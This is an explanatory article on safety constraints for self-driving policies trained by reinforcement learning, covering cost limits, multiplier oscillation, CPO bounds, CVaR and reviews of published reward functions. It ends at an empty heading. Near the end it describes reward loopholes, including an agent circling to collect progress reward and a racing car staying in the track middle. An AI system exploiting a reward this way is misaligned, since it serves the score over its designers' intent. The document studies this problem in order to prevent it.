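# Safety constraints and validation for self-driving policies trained by reinforcement learning

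## Driving policies, rewards, costs and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. In self-driving cars, this training produces a driving policy, which is a function (usually a neural network) that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does next. Most of the training takes place in simulators, because an untrained policy crashes often. Danger affects training only through the numbers used in it, so engineers have to define what counts as unsafe. Before the policy drives among people, someone also has to decide what it must not do and how strictly to enforce this, how to count violations, and what evidence would justify letting it drive. A team can answer one of these questions well and another badly, for instance by forbidding collisions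 in its equations but counting them carelessly.

### A car joining a motorway

In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used the highway-env simulator to model a car merging from a slip road into dense traffic. The car starts 80 metres before a 70-metre merge zone, and all vehicles set off at between 17 and 27 metres per second (roughly 60 to 100 km/h).

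The *state* is the description of the situation that the policy receives. Here it lists, for each nearby vehicle, whether the car can observe it, how far away it is lengthwise and sideways, and its speed relative to the car. An *action* is one of the policy's five options, which are to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The policy assigns a probability to each option and picks one twice a second. An *episode* is one attempt at the merge, and it ends when the car reaches its goal point or hits something.

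The *reward* is a number the policy receives after every decision, and training tries to maximize its total. Li and colleagues give 0.1 when the car's speed is close to the average speed of the traffic and deduct 0.5 when it is not. They also include fixed amounts for safety and for completing the merge. A car that drives too slowly along the slip road for ten seconds therefore loses 10 points over twenty decisions, while a car that keeps pace gains 2. Whether waiting for a better gap still earns a higher total depends on how large a penalty the designers set for a crash.

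Later rewards count for less. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a set of training methods for safe driving, uses γ = 0.99. At two decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 82 per cent of its weight.

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is to record human drivers and train a network to reproduce their actions in each situation. Nobody has to write a reward, and the network can learn without crashing. However, the examples cover only situations that human drivers got into, which include few near-crashes and even fewer of the mistakes that a network makes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning gets into its own situations, including bad ones, and learns from what follows, but this requires a great deal of interaction with a simulated or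 real road. Many designs combine the two methods. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which surveys roughly 100 papers, describes one that uses imitation to follow a path and reinforcement learning for navigation and collision avoidance.

### Costs and cost limits

A crash penalty inside the reward competes with everything else in the sum. The usual way to take it out is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the set-up just described, with the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second number per step, the *cost*, which records unsafe events or states, and a *cost limit* d. As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it, the task is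 to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward and c is the cost. E is the expected value, the average over all drives the policy might produce. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average total cost of a drive at or below d. A common way to enforce the limit is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on cost that training raises while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers otherwise.

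What the limit d permits depends on how the cost is defined. Suppose the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a collision ends the episode, and there is no discounting. Then d = 0.01 allows one collision per hundred merges. With γ = 0.99 and collisions ten seconds into the episode, the same limit allows about 1.2 per hundred, because discounting reduces the cost of each collision to 0.82.

In the merging study the cost is broader. It covers collisions, problems predicted in the near future (such as the slip road running out or a vehicle occupying the target lane), and pointless decisions such as steering to the right once the car has merged. The limit on this cost is therefore not a limit on the crash rate. Li and colleagues vary it between 0 and 0.1 according to traffic density and the user's appetite for risk. A conservative user in dense traffic gets a small limit, and an aggressive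 user in light traffic gets a large one. For example, a risk setting of 45 per cent at a density of 0.57 on their scale gives a limit of 0.0595. This makes it easy to match a car to its user, but it also means that the user's appetite for risk helps determine how much danger the policy may impose on other drivers, who have no say in the setting.

### Constraints that hold at every step

A *state-wise constraint* drops the averaging. In the simplest form it requires

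$$c(s_t,a_t)\le w\quad\text{at every step } t$$

where w is the largest cost that any single moment may have. A minimum distance to other vehicles is a typical driving example. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collision avoidance belongs here, because whether two cars are touching depends on the present state and on nothing that happened earlier in the drive. Under a CMDP, a safe drive can offset a dangerous one, and a cautious first minute can offset a reckless second. A state-wise constraint allows neither exchange.

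Some formulations fall between expected-cost and state-wise constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations, including one that limits the probability that a drive contains any unsafe moment. For example, two policies might each attempt 100 merges, with a cost of 1 for every step spent too close to another car. The first gets too close in one merge, for ten steps, and the second in ten merges, for one step each. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per merge, so an undiscounted CMDP does not distinguish between them. Their probabilities of a breach are 1 and 10 per cent, so a probability limit between those values would accept only the first, while a state-wise constraint would reject both.

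A constraint that applies at every step can be strict or loose. One of the seven formulations requires only that the average over many drives stay within the threshold at each time step, so an individual drive can still exceed it. The strict versions require every drive to comply with probability one. The threshold may also change from step to step, as it must when the speed limit changes along the road.

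*FISAR* (2020), a paper on safe training methods, points out that a per-step constraint can be written as a constraint on a total. Each step of a finite drive scores 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, and the scores are added without discounting. If the expected total must be zero, no drive may contain a breach, apart from drives of probability zero. A constraint that tolerates some violations over a whole drive cannot be converted into a per-step one, because there is no sensible way to divide the budget of violations among individual steps.

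It is hard to train a driving policy to keep its cost at zero. Zhang and colleagues say the cost should be zero at every time step, and they assign a cost of 1 to any collision or departure from the road. However, they run four of their five methods with a cost limit of 0.1 and the fifth with a limit of 0.02. They also acknowledge that a constraint on the average cost over whole drives inevitably allows some unsafe drives. Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often enforce per-step rules outside the learned policy, using a *safety filter* that blocks or replaces actions it cannot show to be safe.

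### Where the policy sits in the vehicle

In a conventional self-driving system, perception turns camera, radar and lidar signals into a list of objects and their positions. Planning then chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. An end-to-end network replaces all or most of these stages with one function that maps sensor data to a path or directly to control commands.

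Reinforcement learning can train one part of a driving system or the whole system. Delavari and colleagues found both approaches in work with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Some policies take raw camera images and output steering and throttle. Others receive exact positions and speeds from the simulator and output a target speed, which an ordinary controller tracks. A low crash rate for the second kind of policy is not evidence about perception, because the simulator supplies the positions and speeds that a real car would have to perceive.

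Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning only to train the choice of manoeuvre. A conventional controller then computes the acceleration and steering angle by repeatedly planning a short way ahead and carrying out the first step of each plan. The cost limit applies only to the choice of manoeuvre, so the controller can still produce a bad trajectory. Their suggestions for reducing the remaining collisions include adding collision constraints to the controller.

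### Replay, reaction and what testers measure

The easiest way to test a driving policy is with a recording of a real drive. In an *open-loop* test, the policy proposes a path at each moment, and the tester measures how far that path lies from the one the human driver took. The recording continues unchanged whatever the policy proposes. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions determine what it meets next, so if it drifts half a metre to the left, its next decision starts from there. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, suggest that small deviations compound in this way until the car fails. For seven published systems, they compared the distance from the recorded path with scores from closed-loop driving in CARLA and found no significant correlation. UniAD, whose paths were closest to the recorded ones, had the second-lowest driving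 score. A sample of seven could miss a weak correlation, but the result agrees with earlier work that they cite.

*Log replay* means that the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. Open-loop tests always use it, but testers can also use it in tests where the policy controls the car. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from recorded traffic, lets the tested car move freely in a simulator while everyone else follows the log. If the policy merges from the slip road two seconds earlier than the recorded driver did, the lorry behind does not brake, and the test may register a crash that a real lorry driver would have prevented. Log replay can also make merging too easy, because a recorded driver who slowed down to let the original car in will slow down again and leave a gap whatever the policy does.

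In reactive simulation, the other vehicles have their own behaviour. In the merging study they follow the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces such formula-driven cars with learned ones and reports more realistic and more varied traffic. With either kind, the result depends on how good the simulated drivers are, so *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive traffic but tests with log replay, to keep flaws in the simulated traffic from affecting the score. Appearance also matters for a policy that works from images. In *RECAST* (2026), the same planner had different closed-loop results depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles.

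Still, some failures appear only in closed-loop tests. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, notes that in an open-loop test the recording fixes the car's progress along the route, so the test cannot reveal a policy that achieves safety by hardly moving. One example is a merging policy that stops at the end of the slip road and stays there.

Collisions are rare enough that testers also measure how close a policy comes to one. *Time to collision* (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. If the merging car pulls in 20 metres ahead of a lorry that is 5 metres per second faster, the TTC is 4 seconds. If the lorry is no faster, the TTC is infinite, even with a gap of 2 metres. TTC therefore misses some situations that matter in a merge. Li and colleagues treat the target lane as occupied when another vehicle is within 5 metres lengthwise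 and differs in speed by at most 1.5 metres per second. Two cars side by side at equal speed meet that condition, but their TTC is infinite.

Any count of events needs an *exposure*, the distance or time driven over which the events were counted. In medium traffic, the finished merging policy collided in 2 of 400 episodes. At about eleven and a half seconds per merge, that is two collisions in some 76 minutes of simulated driving. The hourly rate is very high, but all of that time was spent on a difficult manoeuvre that takes up a tiny part of an ordinary journey. Comparing a rate per merge with a rate per kilometre of mixed driving requires knowing how many merges there are per kilometre.

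A rate also does not apply outside the conditions in which it was measured. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. The 400 episodes support claims only about a one-lane slip road with a short merge zone and traffic in a particular range of speeds and densities. The vehicle model leaves out friction and inertia, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so the result provides no evidence about wet or icy roads.

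### Violations in training and after release

A policy changes throughout training, so the violations counted during training come from a long series of half-trained policies, each of which tries actions partly to find out what happens. Li and colleagues ran half a million steps, about 70 hours of driving at two decisions per second. If all of that driving had been simulated and had included a thousand crashes, nobody would have been hurt, and the final policy could still be good. After release, a single policy drives on real roads and no longer needs to experiment, so the relevant measure is how often it causes harm per kilometre or hour.

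Zhao and colleagues distinguish training methods that guarantee safety only once the policy has converged from those that require every intermediate policy to satisfy the constraint. The stricter guarantee matters most when the policy is trained on a real car. It usually requires more prior knowledge of how the vehicle and its surroundings behave, and it makes exploration more cautious.

A policy that was kept safe during training is not automatically safe afterwards. Li and colleagues protect training with a safety filter that predicts the outcome of each chosen manoeuvre and replaces a dangerous one with a safer one, usually braking. In medium traffic, the average cost of the finished policy was 0.02 with the filter, against 0.13 for a version trained without it. There were 3 collisions in 400 with the filter and 2 in 400 without, too few to show a difference. A further change to the learning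 method brought the filtered version to the 2 in 400 given above. The training data includes the replacement action instead of the rejected one, so the network gets no direct record of where its own choice would have led. In one of Zhang and colleagues' methods, a second, cautious policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high. They store both the action that the main policy proposed and the one that the car carried out, because otherwise the main policy may keep proposing the same unsafe action.

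## What mathematics says about crash penalties and cost limits

A designer can discourage crashes by deducting points for them or by capping their expected number. Both methods have difficulties that no simulator or network can remove, because a serious crash is very unlikely on any single drive.

### How large a crash penalty has to be

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, analysed a crash penalty included in the reward. In their overtaking example, a drive without a crash earns a total between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes, and a drive with a crash earns −r. If a fraction p of drives ends in a crash, crashes contribute −pr to the expected total. When pr is small, a policy can make up for its crashes by completing more manoeuvres.

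Suppose a cautious policy completes 90 per cent of its overtakes and never crashes, while a pushy one completes 99 per cent and crashes once in a million drives. With 1 point for success and −1 for giving up, the pushy policy gains 0.18 per drive. A crash penalty of 1,000 reduces that gain by only 0.001, so training still favours the pushy policy. Training favours the cautious policy only when the penalty exceeds 180,000, which is the gain divided by the probability of a crash. Since the gain can be as large as 2 on this scale, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the penalty r to be much larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of a crash. If p is 10⁻⁹ per drive, the penalty has to be well above a billion.

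Such a penalty makes the total reward R extremely erratic. Lemma 3 in the paper gives a lower bound on its variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}[R]\ \ge\ pr^2-\big(pr+(1-p)\big)^2\ \approx\ pr^2$$

The proof uses the fact that the variance of R is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. Crashes alone contribute pr² to the average of R², and the average of R is at most pr + (1 − p) away from zero. With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, crashes contribute 10¹¹, while the square of the average is at most 121. The standard deviation is therefore about 316,000, even though R lies between −1 and 1 on practically every drive.

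This matters because training uses a sample of drives to estimate how to change the network, and the method they analyse weights each drive in proportion to its total. About one in 1,000 batches of a million drives contains a crash. In the other 999, the penalty has no effect on the update, however large it is. In the batch with a crash, that single crash lowers the average by 10,000 and outweighs everything else. Subtracting a baseline from each total is a standard way to reduce variance, but the baseline has to come from the same erratic data.

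A crash appears about once in 10⁹ sampled drives, so a method that samples drives as they naturally occur and learns about danger only from crashes needs at least that many. Penalizing near-misses or starting drives in dangerous situations provides more frequent signals. Training then optimizes something other than the crash rate on the road, and someone has to establish how the two are related.

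### A learned choice of manoeuvre under fixed constraints

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety constraints belong outside the learned part of the system. They split the policy into a network and a conventional planner that training does not change. The network picks what they call *desires*, which are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for every other vehicle (give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep clear of its path). The planner then searches for the path that best fits these desires.

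The planner scores each path by how far it departs from the desires. For example, if the network has chosen to give way to a car, the target is to reach the crossing point at least 0.5 seconds after that car, and a path that arrives 0.2 seconds after it gets a penalty of 0.3. The planner can trade these penalties against one another, but not against the hard constraints, which rule out any path that leaves the roadway or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time. The network can therefore learn from ordinary rewards for comfort and progress, without a billion-point penalty.

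The guarantee depends on how accurately the planner predicts where other vehicles will be and on how far ahead it looks, which is one second in the experiments. A car at 16 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 2.7 seconds and 21 metres to stop, so a one-second path can satisfy every constraint and still end where a collision is unavoidable. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a later set of formulas for safe distances and required responses, addresses this problem.

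Their experiment concerns a double merge, where vehicles enter a shared stretch of road from both sides and some must cross over. One attempt takes about 250 decisions, and variance also grows with the number of decisions, so they arrange the choices in a graph, with the lane change first, then the speed, then the labels. The lower-level choices can then be learned from episodes of 20 to 30 steps. The simulator, the planner and part of the data were proprietary, and they describe the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. They provide videos but no crash rate or comparison with other methods, so the case for splitting the policy rests on the mathematical argument.

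### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) replaces the fixed penalty with a cost limit d. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost. Training with a Lagrange multiplier λ combines them in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

For a fixed multiplier λ, the term λd does not depend on the policy. Maximizing L is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. As Kushwaha and colleagues put it, λ is the price of violating the constraint. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

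$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

k counts the updates and α scales each one. If the limit is 0.1, the measured cost is 0.3 and α is 0.5, the penalty weight rises by 0.1.

This means the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs when the penalty weight was fixed at 1, and when it was fixed at 5, the robot avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

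However, the argument about rare crashes still applies to a multiplier. To deter the pushy overtaking policy, λ has to exceed 180,000, just as r did. The designer no longer has to choose this value, but training has to find it from the same rare crashes.

A cost limit also allows the policy to take risks up to that limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random, because a mixture of actions can meet a limit exactly. Suppose that entering a tight gap saves time but carries a 2 per cent risk of a crash, that waiting carries no risk, and that the limit is 0.01 crashes per merge. The optimal policy then enters the gap half of the time.

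### Why the multiplier oscillates

Under this rule, the multiplier is a running sum of past violations. It rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks when the cost has just come back to the limit. The penalty is then too high and the policy becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls, and the cost climbs again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this rule as *integral control*, a method from control engineering that reacts only to accumulated error. In their plots, the multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

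The equations show where the cycle comes from. Write x for the network's weights, f(x) for the quantity that training minimizes (here the negative of the reward), and g(x) for the cost minus the limit. In continuous time, the two updates are

$$\dot{x}=-\nabla f-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \dot{\lambda}=\alpha\,g$$

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

$$\ddot{x}+A\dot{x}+\alpha\,g\,\nabla g=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g$$

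This equation has the same form as the one for a mass on a spring. The last term pulls the weights towards the point where the cost equals the limit, and A acts as friction. With too little friction, the system repeatedly overshoots that point.

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier: a *proportional* term, which depends on the current violation, and a *derivative* term, which depends on how fast the cost is changing. Together with the running sum, they form a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, a standard engineering tool. In the equation above, a proportional term with strength β adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, which can only increase the friction. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit, but it may also cause instability.

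For example, suppose the limit is 0.1 and the cost in four successive updates is 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A multiplier equal to the sum of the violations takes the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25, so it is still at its peak when the cost reaches the limit. Adding the current violation to each value gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. This makes the multiplier high while the violation is large and lets it fall sooner afterwards.

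According to *CSPO* (2026), the PID method's extra terms mean more numbers to tune, and the method also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not produce huge updates. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced a later safe-training method, found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers on its tasks, even after considerable tuning. When *LOCU* (2026) tested PID training on a task with several constraints, only a narrow range of settings kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits.

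Oscillation also weakens the theoretical guarantees. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, explain that standard multiplier methods converge only on average. The guarantee applies to a *mixture policy*, which picks at random from all the policies produced during training. Developers normally release a single trained network, which the guarantee does not cover, and the last policy from training can still violate the constraint. Müller and colleagues also point out that driving overcautiously in the next episode does not make up for crashing into a wall, yet the usual way to sum violations lets a very safe episode cancel an unsafe one. A method that violates the constraint in every second episode can therefore have a total violation of zero.

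Müller and colleagues count only the positive violations and prove a bound on their sum for a modified method. The method shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update and rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, and both changes damp the swings. The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, so it does not apply to a neural network that takes continuous positions and speeds as input.

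It also assumes that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. A limit of zero breaks this assumption because the cost is never negative. The multiplier rule can then raise the weight on cost but never lower it. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit of zero for multi-lane driving, but it keeps the weight on cost fixed at 1 and adjusts the direction of each update instead.

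### Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the cost limit. At each update, CPO uses drives with the current policy to estimate how small changes to it would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward among those that keep the estimated cost within d, without carrying over a multiplier from the previous update. Because the estimates are reliable only near the current policy, the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, may not exceed a step size δ.

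If the method solves this problem exactly, the cost of the new policy π′ satisfies

$$J_C(\pi')\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

ε is the largest change in expected total cost that can result, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action there and the old policy choose all later ones.

The experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which makes the second term about 5,600 times ε. Suppose the cost is 1 for a crash that ends the drive, and the new policy's action raises the chance of a crash by one percentage point in a single state. Then ε is at least 0.01, and the bound allows an excess of 56 crashes per drive, although a drive can contain only one. For the bound to guarantee an excess below 0.1, ε must be below 0.00002. Reducing the step size δ tightens the bound slowly, because the bound shrinks with the square root of δ, so dividing it by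 100 requires a δ 10,000 times smaller.

In practice CPO did much better than this worst case. It kept costs close to the limit in simulated tasks with a point-like robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, while a multiplier method with the same advantages often overshot. These results are evidence about the algorithm on those tasks, but the proof guarantees little at the settings used in these tests. It assumes exact averages, whereas the program uses samples and simplified equations. Achiam and colleagues therefore included a recovery step for updates that go wrong. In most tasks they also added a safety margin to the cost, equal to the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This margin gives training a signal before a violation occurs, which helps when violations are rare.

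### What an expected cost can hide

Even a policy that satisfies the cost limit exactly may be unacceptable. Suppose each drive consists of one situation, drawn from 100 equally common types, and the limit is 0.01 crashes per drive. A policy that always crashes when it turns across the path of an oncoming motorcycle, and never otherwise, meets the limit. So does a policy with a 1 per cent chance of crashing in every situation. The first policy has a defect that puts all the risk on one group of people, and its crash rate depends on the mix of traffic. In a city where such turns are five times as common, it crashes in 5 per cent of drives.

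Discounting gives little weight to crashes that happen late in a drive. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead is 300 steps away and has a weight of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If all crashes occur at that point, a cost limit of 0.01 allows a crash in one drive out of five. For such a crash to keep 95 per cent of its weight, γ has to be about 0.99983. This raises the factor in the CPO bound to about 4.8 million, which weakens the guarantee.

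A further difficulty arises when a car has to satisfy several constraints at once. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that has to keep its lane, avoid collisions and stay above a minimum speed. For each constraint they compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network changes that constraint's cost fastest. They call two constraints *redundant* if their gradients point in nearly the same direction, and *conflicting* if they point in nearly opposite directions. In their example, lane keeping and collision avoidance are redundant, while lane keeping and the minimum speed conflict. These relations can change as the policy learns.

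Redundant constraints make training apply the same correction twice, which leads to overcautious driving. Gradients from conflicting constraints can cancel each other. If one gradient is (1, 0) and the other is (−0.9, 0.44), their sum is (0.1, 0.44), so only a tenth of the push in the first direction remains. Training may then settle on a poor compromise, such as a car that creeps along near the edge of its lane. Yao and colleagues stress that the combined constraints still define the right optimum, but training has difficulty reaching it.

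The method goes through the constraints in random order, drops any that is redundant or in conflict with one already kept, and updates the policy using one of those that remain. Its convergence theorem contains an error term that grows with the number of dropped constraints, so training may end near a solution rather than at one.

Combining several kinds of violation into one cost avoids the separate limits, but the policy's choice between violations then depends on their weights. In the multi-lane study, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues set an extra penalty of 100 for a collision and 400 for leaving the permitted area. Under these penalties alone, a policy that must either hit a car or leave the area incurs a smaller penalty by hitting the car.

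### Other kinds of constraint and their price

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of any unsafe moment in a drive, and it weights late events as heavily as early ones. It does not help with the motorcycle example, because the probability of a crash is still 0.01 per drive. If the only cost is a crash that ends the drive, a chance constraint is the same condition as an undiscounted cost limit.

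Chance constraints are also harder to train with, because the standard methods work with sums over steps, and the probability of at least one unsafe step is not such a sum. Wachi and colleagues describe a common substitute, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps. This number is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so any policy that meets the substitute also meets the original constraint, but the substitute can be much too strict. If a typical breach lasts ten steps, the substitute allows only a tenth of the breaches that the original constraint would.

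*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst outcomes. A designer picks a fraction β, such as the worst 5 per cent of drives, and training considers only the average result within that fraction. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, use it for junctions without traffic lights, and define it for the total reward Z as

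$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta}(Z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^{\beta}F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where F_Z⁻¹(τ) is the value that Z stays at or below in a fraction τ of cases. For a cost, the worst outcomes are the highest ones.

CVaR is most useful when violations differ in severity. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 1 in every drive, and another incurs 100 in one drive out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. Both average 1, but over the worst 1 per cent of drives the averages are 1 and 100. If the cost only records whether a crash happened, CVaR adds much less. When the crash probability is below β, CVaR is that probability divided by β. In the motorcycle example with β = 0.05, CVaR is 0.2, so a limit of 0.01 on CVaR rejects the policy, but so does the equivalent limit of 0.0005 on the average cost.

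A CVaR constraint needs more data, because only a fraction β of the drives bears on it. A small β leaves few examples to learn from, while a large β averages rare disasters with milder outcomes. In a task with a simulated robot car, *Saute RL* reports that a CVaR method had an average cost of 1.02 during training, compared with 16.65 for an ordinary multiplier method. The CVaR method's cost was zero at the 90th percentile but 39 at the 99th, so it still left a severe tail. Li, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their risk-sensitive policy has no formal guarantee, and they add a safety filter.

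A state-wise constraint rules out both the motorcycle defect and the discounted late crash, but the designer also has to make sure that the car can always comply. For example, a car can't always keep a gap of at least ten metres ahead, because another driver may cut in at eight. The designer then has to constrain the car's response instead of the gap.

Training with a state-wise constraint is also harder. Kushwaha and colleagues describe turning every violation into a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty, but this brings back the problem of choosing the penalty. Another option is to give every state its own multiplier. There are too many states to list, so a second network has to estimate the multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this worsens the oscillation, partly because the network spreads high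 penalties from dangerous states to safe ones nearby. The paper proposes a way to stabilize the multipliers, but training still adjusts them only from the states it samples, and a new situation on the road may not resemble any of them.

### From a crash rate to a cost limit

Suppose a developer wants at most one crash per million kilometres and trains on episodes of one kilometre. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a crash ends the episode and there is no discounting, the cost limit is

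$$d=\frac{1\ \text{crash}}{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{km}}\times 1\ \text{km per episode}=10^{-6}$$

Discounting lowers the cost limit needed to hold crashes to one per million kilometres. At 50 km/h, one kilometre takes 72 seconds, or 720 steps at ten decisions a second. If crashes are equally likely at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the average weight of a crash is about 0.14, so the limit has to be 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. A developer who leaves it at 10⁻⁶ allows about seven crashes per million kilometres.

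Published limits are far higher. Achiam and colleagues used limits between 0.1 and 10 in their robot tasks, and most of the driving methods in *SafeRL-Kit* used 0.1. If the cost counted crashes in one-kilometre episodes without discounting, a limit of 0.1 would allow one crash every ten kilometres. The published limits apply to other costs and episode lengths, so they can't be read as crash rates, but they show that experience with these algorithms comes from a very different range of limits.

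At a limit of 10⁻⁶, there is almost no usable information for adjusting the multiplier. Suppose each update uses 10,000 episodes and the policy is exactly at the limit. In 99 updates out of 100 there is no crash, so the measured cost is zero and the multiplier falls. In the other, a single crash gives a measured cost of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the limit. The multiplier also rises very slowly when the policy is much too dangerous. With α = 0.01 and a crash in every thousand episodes, it gains about 0.00001 per update. If accepting that risk can raise the policy's reward by 0.18 per episode, the multiplier has to reach about 180, which takes 18 million updates. Scaling up the cost and the limit together makes the steps larger but does not reduce the relative noise.

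Developers can train on a more frequent event than a crash, such as a close approach to another car. If one close approach in 10,000 led to a crash, a target of one crash per million kilometres would become a limit of 0.01 close approaches per kilometre. That ratio has to come from data, and it can change during training, because a policy can learn to avoid the harmless close approaches but not the dangerous ones. The training episodes also have to contain each kind of situation as often as real roads do, or the developer has to reweight them. If motorway merges are a hundred times as common in training as on the road, the average cost per training kilometre does not measure the crash rate on real roads, which is the rate the target limits.

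## What reviews of published reward functions found

A crash penalty has to be very large to deter a very rare crash, but the penalties in published driving research are small. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. They studied ten closely and wrote to most of those papers' authors for missing details. Only one of the ten fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end a drive.

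"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies eight checks to published reward functions, regardless of training method. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty. Those four look for unsafe hints about how to drive, rankings of drives that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a policy can learn to exploit. The other four only raise a warning. They look for outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions. For example, a reward that omits passenger comfort gives the policy no reason to avoid harsh acceleration.

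### Paying for habits instead of outcomes

A car that earns reward only on arrival gets almost no guidance early in training, because an untrained policy rarely arrives. Designers therefore add *reward shaping*, which is extra reward for behaviour they expect to help. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this. In these papers, cars earned rewards for overtaking or keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalties for changing lanes or steering anything but straight ahead. The behaviour encouraged usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves over to get away from an erratic driver.

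Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose a designer gives every state a score Φ and pays the car the change in Φ at each step. Without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel over a drive:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero wherever a drive can end, all drives from the same starting point receive the same total bonus, so the bonus cannot change their ranking. A bonus for every second spent in the middle of the lane can change it. Eight of the closely studied papers used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the reward for outcomes or discussed any guarantee that it would preserve the ranking.

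Shaping can also create a loophole, where the policy gets more reward by doing something the designer did not want. The classic case is an agent that circles forever to collect reward for progress. Knox and colleagues suggest testing for a suspected loophole by taking a drive with the unwanted behaviour, removing that behaviour with as few other changes as possible, and comparing the total rewards. They found nothing as blatant as circling in the driving papers, perhaps because designers change the reward as soon as they see such behaviour. They found a milder case in a paper by Jaritz and colleagues, who trained a car in a racing game. The reward favoured the middle of the track, and the car stayed there even where another line was better.

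### Crashing halfway or staying parked

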